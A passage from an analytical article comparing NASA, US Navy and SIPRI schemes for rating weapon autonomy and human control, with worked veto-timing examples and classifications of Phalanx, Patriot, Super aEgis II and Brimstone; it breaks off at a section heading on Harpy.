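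This scale mostly measures where a machine's behaviour comes from, so it can give very different ratings from NASA's "act" column. A drone that learns from experience but waits for a person to approve every shot would be at the top level of the industrial scale, 4, but only at level 3 of 8 for acting. A landmine follows one built-in rule, which would put it at level 2 of the industrial scale, but it is at level 8 for acting because it explodes without any human interaction.

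NATO took longer to define autonomy officially. In 2016, Haider and Catarrasi found no NATO definition of an autonomous weapon, although NATO's glossary mentioned "autonomous munitions" in another entry without explaining them. NATO has since adopted definitions that distinguish automated from autonomous systems by predictability. In the wording that Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, an autonomous system also decides and acts to reach its goals within defined limits, based on its knowledge and a changing picture of the situation. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes autonomous drones in similar terms in *The Challenges Posed by 21st Century Warfare and Autonomous Systems* and adds that the operator sets their parameters and objectives. A machine can therefore be autonomous in this sense even when a person sets its goals.

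Like the industrial scale, these definitions do not specify whether anyone must approve an attack. The NATO book grew out of a study in 2013 and 2014 by the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), a programme of 19 countries, NATO and the European Union. MCDC's *Policy Guidance* came closer to addressing approval with an earlier definition, which describes autonomy as the extent to which a system or a particular function can operate "with varying levels of oversight by a human controller". Williams, who worked on the study, later recommended the phrase "system with autonomous functions" in place of "autonomous system", because people always control some parts of a military system.

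Current NATO policy has no numbered levels. In the summary of its Autonomy Implementation Plan, NATO says that it wants its members to reach a "shared understanding and characterisation" of autonomous systems and to "effectively manage different levels of autonomy", but it doesn't define those levels. Instead it applies six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence:

- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
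- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability
- bias mitigation

For lethal autonomous weapons, NATO also follows the guiding principles that governments endorsed at the UN talks in 2019. These principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons.

In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) objects that these principles give no threshold for lethal action. He imagines three allies whose weapons and sensors work together on one network. One ally requires a human to authorise every attack, a second permits autonomous attacks inside an area approved in advance, and a third treats the same attack as self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. If the network attacks within seconds, nobody has settled whose rule applies or who is responsible for the result.

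The scenario is invented, but allies' policies do differ. Oktenli notes that Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejects lethal autonomous weapons entirely outside human control, while US policy permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". He proposes that each country state its threshold in machine-readable form, and that a shared system apply the strictest threshold and record which one it used.

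NASA's "act" column could help with part of this, since finding the strictest of several limits only requires ranking them. A country that insists on approving each attack would declare level 3, and one that accepts a fixed veto window would declare level 4. A system they shared would then operate at level 3. But the column can't record conditions such as the one set by the second ally in Oktenli's scenario, which permits autonomous attacks only inside an approved area.

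## The US Navy's six levels

The Office of Naval Research's six levels run from a machine that acts only on a person's commands to one that needs no human help. NASA's scale gives a system four numbers, one for each step of the OODA loop, but the Navy scale gives it only one. Williams and Scharre reprint the full definitions, which this table shortens:

| Level | What the machine can do | Everyday example | Naval example |
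|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | Acts only on a person's commands, but may display information from its sensors | A radio-controlled toy car with a battery warning light | An underwater robot that an operator steers with a joystick |
| 2. Human assisted | Adds to what a person is doing, but cannot act without the person's input | Anti-skid brakes | Steering gear that turns a heavy rudder as the helmsman moves the wheel |
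| 3. Human delegated | Takes over a limited control task when a person switches it on | Cruise control | An autopilot that holds a ship's heading |
| 4. Human supervised | Does a wide variety of things within the tasks it has; a supervisor can easily understand and redirect it | A robot vacuum cleaner that shows its route on the owner's phone | An uncrewed boat that patrols an assigned area while an operator watches |
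| 5. Mixed initiative | Can start activities itself, as can the human | A car in which either the driver or the software can start a lane change | An underwater vehicle that can change its search plan, as can its operator |
| 6. Fully autonomous | Needs no human intervention in anything its designers meant it to do, under the conditions they planned for | A thermostat | An ocean glider, a small underwater craft that collects data on long missions |

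Only the definitions of levels 2 and 3 include examples. Those for level 2 are automatic transmissions and anti-skid brakes, and those for level 3 are automatic flight and engine controls. The two levels differ in whether the human and the machine work at the same time. Anti-skid brakes work while the driver is pressing the pedal, whereas the autopilot and the helmsman never steer the ship at the same time.

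### Names shared with the standards institute

The printed definition of level 1 is garbled. It attributes all of the system's activity to a "human-initiated environment", but people don't initiate environments, so some words are probably missing. The level's name, "human-operated", also appears in the terminology for unmanned systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008) defines it as remote control or teleoperation. In both, a person directs the machine more or less continuously, and under remote control the machine "takes no initiative". The Navy's level 1 almost certainly means that everything the machine does results from human commands.

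NIST also uses the names of levels 2, 3 and 4, but not always in the same sense. At the Navy's level 2, the machine assists the human, whereas NIST's "human-assisted" machine needs human help during a task. A delivery robot that stops at a kerb and waits for someone to steer it across the road is human-assisted in NIST's sense. It would probably be above level 2 on the Navy scale, because it can drive most of the way without human input.

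NIST separates its categories by how detailed the human's instructions are. The operator of a human-assisted mine-hunting boat might correct individual turns. The operator of a human-delegated boat would assign tasks, such as searching a particular square of sea. The operator of a human-supervised boat would assign a whole mission, such as checking a shipping channel, and mostly monitor the boat. NIST defines "fully autonomous" separately, as a mode of operation, and has no entry for "mixed initiative".

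### Who wrote the levels?

The levels existed by 2008, the date of the BAE Systems overview that Williams cites, but their author is unknown. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, by Huang, Messina and Albus, reports on a July 2003 workshop where US agencies compared their definitions of autonomy levels. The paper lists work by the Air Force, the Army and NIST, but none by the Navy. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005), a study written to advise the Navy, describes a four-level scale for uncrewed combat aircraft and a ten-level Army scale, but not the Navy's six levels.

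The levels may date from between 2005 and 2008, or they may be older and little known outside the Office of Naval Research. By 2005 the agency was already using the name of level 5 in a project called "Risk-Aware, Mixed-Initiative Dynamic Replanning". It is also unclear whether the Navy took names from NIST or the reverse. A member of the Naval Research Laboratory was on the committee that wrote the earlier edition of NIST's terminology, and someone from the Office of Naval Research contributed to the 2008 edition. The levels may also have a British connection, since Williams mentions a UK defence research centre that used a similar approach.

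### What moves a system up the scale

A system's level depends on who may start an action, how broad a task people give the system, and how well they can understand the system.

At levels 1 and 2, the machine needs human input when it acts. At level 3, a person only has to switch it on. A level 4 machine can start activities by itself, but only within its current tasks. At level 5 it can also start activities outside those tasks, and at level 6 it can start any activity without anyone else's involvement.

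The range of tasks widens from "limited control activity" at level 3 to a wide variety of activities at level 4, but level 6 has no minimum range. A thermostat qualifies for level 6 because it needs no help with its one task, yet it also fits level 3 because that task is a limited control activity that a person switches on. Participants in the 2003 workshop wanted to avoid this kind of result. According to Huang and colleagues, they agreed that washing machines should not count as highly autonomous, because task complexity and the ability to adapt to surroundings also matter.

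The National Research Council proposed measuring independence and complexity separately. Its "degree of autonomy" is roughly the share of a mission's functions that the system handles without a human directing it in real time, from 0 to 100 percent. "Mission complexity" is low, medium or high. A thermostat is 100 percent autonomous at a very simple task, while a crewed fighter aircraft has a complex mission but little autonomy. When the council plotted existing uncrewed vehicles on both measures, several fell close to a single line, and the more autonomous ones had more complex missions. It argued that ranking systems on a single list of levels means assuming this pattern, although designers could choose other combinations of the two.

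NIST made a similar change. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2004), the earlier edition of its terminology, based the level of autonomy on human involvement and the difficulty of the mission and the environment. The 2008 edition bases the level on independence from humans and rates the other two separately. The Navy scale still combines independence and variety of tasks in one number.

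Only levels 4 and 5 require the machine to be understandable to people. That makes sense for the lower levels, since something like cruise control does little that needs explaining. But level 6 does not require it either, even though its machines depend least on people.

### Level 4: a supervisor who understands

A level 4 system must give enough insight into its workings for its supervisor to understand it easily and redirect it appropriately. Whether it does so depends partly on the supervisor, so a patrol boat could be at level 4 with an engineer who helped to build it but not with a tired sailor watching ten such boats. The definition includes no test of the supervisor's understanding, such as asking them to predict what the boat will do next.

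A machine that does many different things but that nobody understands has no obvious place on the scale. It does too much for level 3 and fails the main condition of level 4. It could be at level 6 if it never needs help, so making a machine more independent could give it a level without making it easier to understand.

A supervisor also needs a working link and enough time to redirect a machine, and the definition includes neither. In one Office of Naval Research programme, which the Navy demonstrated in April 2003, an underwater vehicle was to report the type, position and bearing of threats to a submarine. The submarine would assign it surface targets to find and identify. This is close to level 4, but only while the two can communicate. The National Research Council points out that underwater vehicles need more autonomy on board because they often have to work out of contact with an operator.

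Huang defines an emergency stop as a command that cuts power to all moving functions. A drone in flight would crash if this happened, so it needs a different emergency procedure.

At level 4, the human can give "top-level permissions or direction", so one order can cover many actions. If a supervisor sends a boat to search a harbour, the boat may choose its own route, speed and sensor settings. The level's definition does not specify whether any of these choices needs separate approval.

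### Level 5: shared initiative

At level 5, both the human and the machine can start activities in response to what the sensors detect. Suppose an underwater vehicle is mapping the seabed when it detects an unknown submarine. A level 4 vehicle would have to keep mapping unless its task also covered submarines or its supervisor redirected it. A level 5 vehicle could stop mapping and follow the submarine without being told to. The US Army Research Laboratory similarly describes mixed-initiative systems as ones in which humans and intelligent software share decisions, to combine human insight with autonomous control.

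The operator and the vehicle may start incompatible actions. For example, the operator might order the vehicle home while it is still following the submarine. The Navy's definition calls for "a variety of means" to regulate the machine's authority in relation to its operators, but does not specify who must prevail. A vehicle that always obeys the operator and one that finishes what it had started before turning back could both be at level 5, although the operator of the first would have far more control.

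The definition also requires people to understand the machine's behaviour as they understand their own. People cannot always explain why they did something, so this may be no stricter than level 4's requirement of easy understanding, though it sounds stricter. An engineer would need a more definite standard to test a machine against.

NIST's closest equivalent is a human role, "teammate", rather than a level of machine autonomy. The teammate does part of the mission while the machine does another, and they coordinate when they need to. The teammate may also command the machine by giving it tasks or plans for carrying them out, but NIST's entry does not specify whether the machine may change those plans.

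### Level 6: within planned conditions

A system at Level 6, the top of the scale, needs no intervention in its *designed activities* across all *planned* environmental conditions. Designers set both limits, so a machine with modest abilities can reach Level 6 if its job is easy enough.

Ocean gliders are a good example. The Naval Research Advisory Committee's *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012) describes them as fully autonomous because they can carry out simple, long missions in a benign environment with little human intervention. The committee calls BAMS, a maritime surveillance drone, only semi-autonomous, even though it is more sophisticated, because it has to work in a more complex environment. (The committee did not use the Navy scale for this comparison. Level 6 requires that the system need no intervention at all, so a glider that sometimes needs help would fall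 short.)

Changing the planned conditions can also change a system's level, even if the system stays the same. A boat designed for calm seas, where it needs no help, is at level 6. If its designers later add storms to the planned conditions, and the boat needs an operator in a storm, it is no longer at level 6.

The definition doesn't cover what the system should do outside the planned conditions. NIST's definition of full autonomy is similarly limited to operation "within a defined scope", but it also requires the machine to adapt to its circumstances. According to Huang, a machine that cannot continue as planned can adapt by making a new plan, stopping or hovering until someone instructs it, or carrying on in a degraded condition. If the machine is armed, whether it stops or carries on could determine whether someone gets hurt.

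A level 6 glider needs no human intervention, but an operator may still be able to recall it or switch it off. The level alone does not show whether this is possible.

### One number for a whole system

None of the six definitions mentions weapons, targets or the use of force. They refer to "the system" and do not rate its functions separately. Suppose a boat navigates by itself but fires its gun only when a sailor gives the order. It is not at level 6, because one of its designed activities needs a human. Level 4 might describe the boat reasonably well, but that rating would not show that a person controls each shot. Another level 4 boat might be allowed to fire at anything that enters a certain area.

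Williams thinks simple scales like this give policymakers a useful general idea of autonomy and are easy to include in legal or policy guidance. But he considers them too ambiguous for engineering, partly because they do not refer to particular functions. He also shows that the word "system" is unclear, because in defence it usually covers the crew, control station and communication links as well as the vehicle. A Predator drone, for example, has nobody on board, but its system includes a large ground crew. If the Navy scale used the word in this broad sense, it would be hard to say what a "fully autonomous" system was, since humans would be part of it.

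A later version of the related NIST terminology, quoted by Williams, excludes missiles, rockets and artillery from its definition of unmanned systems but includes "unattended munitions". The National Research Council listed authorising the use of weapons among the tasks for which even highly autonomous systems need humans. This authorisation is a separate decision about one activity, which the Navy scale has no way to record.

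### Use today

There is little sign that the Navy still classifies its systems by these levels, although an office within it may. In 2012, the Navy asked the Naval Research Advisory Committee to define or characterise autonomy for maritime systems. After meeting more than 80 experts, the committee declined to choose one definition because users and researchers in different fields meant different things by the word. A user, for example, would consider a robot highly autonomous if it was easy to give it a task and trust it to finish with little supervision. The committee also found no general agreement on how much an armed unmanned system should be allowed to do by itself.

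The Defense Department was moving away from levels of autonomy at the same time. The Defense Science Board rejected them in 2012, and *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) later presented the board's alternative, a framework with three facets, one of which concerns the scope of control. The department's directive on autonomous weapons has its own categories.

More recent work on naval systems is organised differently again. *Delivering Advanced Unmanned Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence for Naval Superiority* (Calfee, 2021) draws on interviews with more than 145 experts and divides the Navy's research into seven areas, including navigation, communications, sensors and "mission autonomy". Calfee, a Navy captain, was concerned with how the Navy organised and paid for this research, so a ranking of finished machines would have been of little use. When Rachel Riley, the head of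 the Office of Naval Research, discussed its record on autonomy in April 2026, she named individual projects, including the REMUS underwater vehicles and the uncrewed ships Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk (Duffie, 2026, *‘We Think in Decades’*).

There is clearer evidence that others used NIST's terminology. By 2008, published standards for uncrewed aircraft, undersea vehicles and rescue robots had adopted or cited it. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) still used NIST's definitions, with four levels starting at remote control.

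## Translating between the three schemes

The table below matches SIPRI's categories with the levels of the other two schemes. It is an interpretation of the published definitions, not an official conversion. A weapon can navigate at one level and fire at another, so the table covers only the attack itself and uses only the "act" column of NASA's scale.

| SIPRI category | NASA "act" level | Navy level |
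|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2; 3 if the delegated task stops short of firing; 4 if a person permits each attack |
| On the loop | 4 and 5; 6 and 7 if an override can still prevent the harm | 4 if one permission covers several attacks; 6 if someone can still stop the weapon |
| Out of the loop | 8; 6 and 7 if an override comes too late | 6 if nobody can stop the weapon |
| No counterpart | None | 5 |

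Most of the table depends on whether the weapon attacks when the operator does nothing and, if it does, whether a person can still prevent the harm. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) make the same two distinctions in their study of US policy, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. A human in the loop carries out the attack and can intervene in it, while a human on the loop can only intervene in an attack that the system carries out.

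Scholars still use the loop categories. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines "on" and "out of" the loop in Human Rights Watch's wording. But Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) point out in *Human control of AI systems* that there is not yet a comprehensive framework for what each category involves in practice. Translating the categories therefore takes judgement, and some rows need much more of it than others.

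### The easier matches

At "act" levels 1 to 3, nothing happens until a person acts or approves, so the human is in the loop. SIPRI also calls this category "semi-autonomous", which is an odd description of level 1, where an ordinary rifle would belong, but no other category comes closer. In the table, level 2 is in this category on the assumption that the computer, which stands by for emergencies, can't fire without an order. If a gun could fire by itself when the sailor operating it collapsed, the human would no longer be in the loop at that moment.

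Navy levels 1 and 2 fit for the same reason. Level 3 fits if the delegated task is something like keeping the gun pointed at a moving target while a sailor decides whether to shoot. The Navy's definition refers to a "limited control activity", which hardly describes choosing and attacking targets. If the sailor delegated the firing as well, the gun would need no human input after being switched on, and the sailor would be on the loop at best.

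"Act" levels 4 and 5 fall under "on the loop" because the weapon fires unless a human vetoes the shot beforehand. Level 8 allows no human interaction, so it falls under "out of the loop".

In American usage, an "autonomous" weapon can have a human on the loop or out of it, while SIPRI uses "fully autonomous" only when the human is out of the loop. The Pentagon's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon system, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes supervised weapons that an operator can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the Pentagon's "operator-supervised" weapons with a human on the loop and its "semi-autonomous" weapons with a human in the loop. The American terms may have changed since, because a presidential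 memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

Translating between the schemes also requires knowing how people operate the weapon in practice. The arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final decision to attack. That would put the human in the loop and the drone at "act" level 3.

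### Override before and after execution

At "act" levels 6 and 7, where the operator can override an action only after it happens, the SIPRI category depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. Suppose an uncrewed boat changes its patrol route by itself and informs its operator, who disagrees and orders it back. The detour wastes some fuel and a few minutes, but the operator still controls where the boat patrols. If the boat fires a missile by itself and hits a ferry, an override can't help the people on board. Both actions are at level 6, but the operator is on the loop for the route change and out of the loop for the missile strike.

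Many cases fall between these two, because harm can take time to arrive. An override prevents it only if:

time to inform the operator + time to judge + time for the command to work < time from action to harm

Suppose a boat fires a missile that takes 40 seconds to reach its target. The computer informs the operator 2 seconds after launch, the operator needs 8 seconds to see that the target is wrong, and the abort command takes 3 seconds to work. The operator can therefore stop the missile 13 seconds after launch, with 27 seconds to spare, and is on the loop. If the boat fires the same missile from so close that it arrives in 10 seconds, the operator is out of the loop, although the "act" level is still 6.

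Level 7 is worse for the operator because the computer informs them only if the situation requires it. If the software doesn't report the launch, the operator never starts judging it, even when the flight lasts 40 seconds. A level 7 weapon can have a human on the loop only if the software reports every attack or the operator learns of it some other way.

When a weapon fires repeatedly, an operator can be too late to save some targets but in time to save others. Suppose a gun misclassifies five fishing boats as attackers and fires at one every 5 seconds. An operator who recognises the mistake 8 seconds after the first shot, and can stop the gun at once, saves the last three boats but not the first two.

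The missile examples take "execution" to mean the launch. If it means the impact, an abort command in flight is a veto before execution, and the same missile could be at level 4 or 5. For weapons, it is sensible to treat an attack as executed once nobody can prevent the harm. Levels 4 and 5 then always count as on the loop. Levels 6, 7 and 8 count as out of the loop for that attack, although at levels 6 and 7 a human may still be able to stop the next one.

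The three bands that Proud and colleagues drew don't match SIPRI's categories. Their middle band, levels 3 to 5, includes weapons with a human in the loop and weapons with a human on the loop. Their top band, levels 6 to 8, matches "out of the loop" only if every override at levels 6 and 7 comes too late.

### Navy levels 4, 5 and 6

A level 4 machine acts under "top-level permissions or direction" from a human. Permission to "fire at contact 12" covers one attack, so the human is in the loop. Permission to "defend the ship until midnight" covers any number of attacks on targets the machine selects, so the human is on the loop, provided they can redirect the machine in time.

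Permission to attack a group is harder to classify. Just Security describes a commander who approves a drone attack on a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. US policy doesn't clearly specify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, so it is uncertain whether the drones should have authority to search for the tanks one by one.

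One workable test is whether the commander could have pointed out every target when giving permission. If ten tanks are still together when the drones arrive, the commander has in effect selected all ten and is in the loop. If the drones have to identify which tanks in the area belonged to the formation, they are selecting targets themselves. The commander is then on the loop at best, and out of the loop if nobody can call the drones back.

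Level 5 has no SIPRI counterpart because either the human or the machine can start a new action. An underwater vehicle might begin following a submarine without an order but still need permission to fire. Another might be free to fire as well. Both could be at level 5, but the human is in the loop only for the first vehicle's attacks.

In SIPRI's categories, either the human or the machine does the task, and the other at most approves or supervises it. Tsamados and colleagues distinguish supervision from human–machine teaming, in which people and machines can switch roles as the situation changes. They call supervision "negative control" because the human steps in only to correct the system when something goes wrong, which is close to SIPRI's wording for "on the loop". Teaming allows what they call "positive control", in which the human contributes to the system's behaviour throughout. Navy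 level 5 resembles teaming more than supervision. Teaming is not necessarily safer, however, and Tsamados and colleagues note that research on it has focused more on performance than on human control.

A weapon at Navy level 6 needs no human intervention but may still allow it. For example, a reliable missile with a working abort command could be at level 6 with a human on the loop. Level 6 is easy to confuse with "out of the loop" because both are labelled "fully autonomous".

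### What each scheme leaves out

SIPRI's categories depend on whether a human is in a position to intervene, so a weapon's category can change when its radio link fails. On NASA's scale, the same weapon could stay at level 4, because its software would still allow time for a veto even though no veto could reach it. The same is true if the link works but the operator has left the room. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive addressed part of this problem by prohibiting a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that has lost contact from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

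NASA's scale also describes what the computer shows the human at each step. Suppose two guns each give their operator ten seconds to veto a shot. The first displays all the radar data and highlights the relevant parts, while the second displays only a light showing that its software is running. Both operators are on the loop, and both guns are at "act" level 4. The guns differ clearly only in the "observe" column, where the first is at level 4 and the second at level 7. On the Navy scale, the second gun would probably fail the requirement that its supervisor can easily understand it, but the Navy's definition doesn't specify which information is missing.

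The Navy scale adds initiative and understandability. Two patrol boats might both wait for an order before firing, but one searches only the area its operator assigned, while the other may leave that area to investigate something suspicious. Both have a human in the loop for firing and are at "act" level 3, but only the second has the initiative of Navy level 5. Understandability also depends on more than the amount of information on a screen, because an operator could see every radar signal and still not know why the software considers one of them hostile. NASA's "decide" column covers part of this by recording whether the computer gives reasons, but not whether the operator understands them.

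### Three, six and 4,096 possibilities

SIPRI has 3 categories, the Navy has 6 levels and NASA's scale has 4,096 possible profiles. Each "act" level on NASA's scale can be combined with 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 settings of the other three columns. "In the loop" covers three "act" levels, or 1,536 profiles. Levels 4 and 5 together cover 1,024 profiles. Levels 6 and 7 also cover 1,024, but their category depends on when the override works. Level 8 covers the remaining 512.

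Most of this difference comes from rating four steps separately, not from having more levels. The "act" column alone has only eight possibilities. Rating each step with SIPRI's three categories, in keeping with its functional approach, would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 profiles, and using the Navy's six levels would give 1,296.

The extra detail can be important. At 8-8-8-3 (observe, orient, decide, act), the computer shows the operator no data, analysis or options, then asks for permission to fire. At 3-3-3-3, it shows all the data, leaves the interpretation to the operator and gives priority to the operator's ranking of the options. SIPRI would put both operators in the loop. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, the US delegation to the UN talks similarly said that an operator who only reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use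 of force".

If one scheme leaves out a detail, translating its label into another scheme can't recover it. Someone who knows only that a weapon has a human on the loop can't tell whether it is at "act" level 4, 5, 6 or 7. "Navy level 4" is even less informative, because the human could be either in or on the loop.

More levels are not always more useful, however. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, uses only five, all specific to weapons:

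1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey, who chaired a group campaigning for limits on military robots, considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the human really deliberates. He rejects levels 3 to 5. He objects to level 3 because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. His boundary between acceptable and unacceptable control therefore falls within SIPRI's "in the loop" category. NASA's "act" column doesn't show this boundary either, since a weapon at Sharkey's level 2 or 3 could be at "act" level 3. Sharkey's levels 2 and 3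 differ in how the human and the computer choose the target, which belongs mainly to the "decide" column.

### A veto that comes too late

Firlej and Taeihagh compare two imaginary weapons that select their own targets. Nobody can override Weapon A once it has started, whereas Weapon B's operator has a very short time to override it. Firlej and Taeihagh ask whether a human really controls Weapon B. An example with invented numbers shows how a human can lack real control even when every label suggests supervision.

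A ship defends itself with small missiles that nobody can call back after launch. Its radar detects an object 6,000 metres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. The ship has to fire before the object comes within 1,500 metres, which leaves 15 seconds. The software needs 10 of them to classify the object, and the operator has the other 5 to veto the launch. But the operator needs 8 seconds to judge whether the software is right.

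| Time after detection | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The radar detects the object |
| 10 seconds | The software classifies it as hostile and shows it to the operator |
| 15 seconds | The veto window closes and the ship fires |
| 18 seconds | The operator would have finished judging the target |

Under SIPRI's scheme, this weapon is human-supervised. It is at "act" level 4 on NASA's scale, and the Navy calls its own level 4 "human supervised". Yet the operator is always 3 seconds too late to make an informed veto. The weapon does not clearly fail the Navy's requirement that its supervisor can redirect it "appropriately", because that requirement has no time limit.

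The operator can still veto within 5 seconds, but only by guessing. Suppose that of 100 objects the software classifies as hostile, 95 are enemy missiles and 5 are harmless aircraft. An operator who never vetoes lets the ship fire at all five aircraft, while one who always vetoes saves the aircraft but lets all 95 missiles through. Tossing a coin each time would, on average, save 2.5 aircraft and let 47.5 missiles through. With 8 seconds and perfect judgement, the operator would save all five aircraft and let no missiles through. Real operators would probably learn something in 5 seconds, so they might do better than a coin. But Sharkey argues that a short veto window gives people no time to doubt the computer's choice and makes them more likely to accept it.

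In Sheridan and Verplank's older version of Sheridan's scale, as quoted by Tsamados and colleagues, the level 6 computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". By 1992, Sheridan's level 6 gave the human only "a restricted time to veto", and NASA used similar wording for its "act" levels 4 and 5. The ship's 5-second window would not qualify as level 6 under the older wording.

The designers could help the operator without changing the "act" level. If the software showed its unfinished analysis after 5 seconds instead of waiting until it had classified the object, the operator would have 10 seconds before the ship fired. That would be enough if judging the rougher information still took no more than 8 seconds.

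A higher "act" level could also give the human more control. Suppose the object is a friendly helicopter flying at 60 metres per second. It would take 75 seconds to come within 1,500 metres, and the software would use 10 of those, leaving 65 for the operator. At level 4, the ship would still fire after the fixed 5 seconds, but at level 5 the window can depend on the situation, so the software could give the operator all 65.

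A 10-second window may be long enough for one target but too short for two. If two objects appear at once and the operator judges them one after the other, the second judgement takes until 16 seconds after they appear on the screen. The pressure on operators may also be increasing. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports this warning from a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

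Even with enough time, operators need to know when to use the veto. Firlej and Taeihagh found no specific guidelines on this in the 2012 US directive. If the ship's operator is 70 percent sure that an object is a missile, more time may not make the decision easier, so someone has to decide in advance how much doubt justifies a veto.

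## The three schemes applied to real weapons

The table below classifies five weapons, one type of drone and one target-recommendation program under all three schemes. The entries for the five weapons rely mainly on 2017 descriptions by Boulanin and Verbruggen. Armed forces keep many details secret, so several entries are conditional.

| Weapon and mode | SIPRI category | NASA "act" level | Navy level |
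|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | On the loop, if the crew can stop a burst in time | 5; 6 if the crew can only stop the next burst | 6 |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | In the loop | 3 | 4 |
| Patriot, automatic | On the loop | 4 or 5 | 4, with reservations |
| Super aEgis II, operator fires | In the loop | 3 | 4 |
| Super aEgis II, supervised | On the loop | 4 to 6 | 4 |
| Super aEgis II, unsupervised | Out of the loop | 8, or lower if the software still accepts a veto | 6, depending on its job |
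| Brimstone, guided by laser | In the loop | 3 | 3 |
| Brimstone, searching an area | Out of the loop | 8 | 6 |
| Harpy | Out of the loop | 8 | 6 |
| Drone that loses its link, target chosen by pilot | In the loop, though nobody can stop it | 3 | 3 |
| Drone that loses its link, target chosen by software | Out of the loop | 8 | 6 |
| Lavender | In the loop | 3 at most | 2 |

### Phalanx

Before Phalanx fires, its software checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and whether its speed is within a range that sailors can adjust. These checks don't identify the object. Guns of this kind also rarely have IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that sends an aircraft a coded question and treats it as friendly if it answers correctly. A friendly aircraft that flew towards the ship at a speed within the range could pass all three checks. Crews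 reduce this risk by loading the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into their air defence systems. Otherwise, only a sailor who knows what the object is can stop the gun from firing at it.

Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that such guns normally operate with a human on the loop, because they are a ship's last defence. Level 5 on NASA's scale fits best, since the time for a veto depends on the missile's speed and the distance at which the radar detects it. If the crew can react only once the gun is firing, the level is 6 and the crew is out of the loop for that target.

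The Navy scale gives a more alarming result. Phalanx has only one job, so it falls outside Level 4, which requires a wide variety of activities. But it needs no help with that job, so it qualifies as "fully autonomous", as a thermostat would, even though a sailor can switch it off.

### Patriot

Patriot is a mobile US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. It has two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the attack. In both modes the operator can also abort a missile in flight.

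SIPRI's categories and NASA's "act" column both separate the two modes clearly, but the Navy scale does not, because its level 4 covers permission for either one attack or many.

The automatic mode does not clearly meet even level 4, which requires that a supervisor can easily understand and redirect the system. Hawley says that the mode has few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence an attack. Level 6 is also a poor fit. The mode's software came from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude, almost anything that looked like a missile probably was one. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly aircraft and airliners, where it needs people to sort out the ambiguous cases. The same software could therefore be at level 6 in Safeguard and at a lower level in Patriot.

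### Super aEgis II

The South Korean company DODAAM makes the Super aEgis II, a gun turret that can reportedly detect a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km at night. It has a mode for each of SIPRI's categories. In the in-the-loop mode, an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot.

In the out-of-the-loop mode, nobody watches the gun, but if its software still allows a veto, the gun could be at "act" level 4 instead of 8.

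The gun's level on the Navy scale depends on how its designers describe its job. It recognises people mainly by heat and movement and can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. It reaches level 6 if its job is to shoot anyone who enters a strip of land, which it can do without help, but falls short if its job is to shoot only enemy soldiers. The same gun therefore gets a higher level of autonomy when the designers describe its job more crudely. According to reports that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, DODAAM was working on software to recognise uniforms, but this would help the gun identify enemy soldiers only if they wore uniforms and civilians didn't.

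### Brimstone

The Dual-Mode Brimstone is a British missile that can attack either a target a person has chosen or one it finds itself. In one mode, somebody points a laser at the target and the missile follows the reflection. In the other, the operator programs a search area and the missile uses radar images to find armoured vehicles there. It can reportedly recognise buses, cars and buildings as invalid targets. When several missiles attack together, they can coordinate so that they don't all hit the same vehicle.

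Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Brimstone has no in-the-loop mode, but they also write that the laser gives the operator control if needed. An operator who marks a particular tank with the laser has selected the target, so the laser mode counts as in-the-loop. The area search is out-of-the-loop because nobody can intervene after launch.

In the search mode, people protect civilians mainly by choosing the area the weapon searches. The operator has to judge before launch whether civilians or friendly forces are inside it. That judgement becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies, because people and vehicles move.

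### Harpy and "input at some stage"

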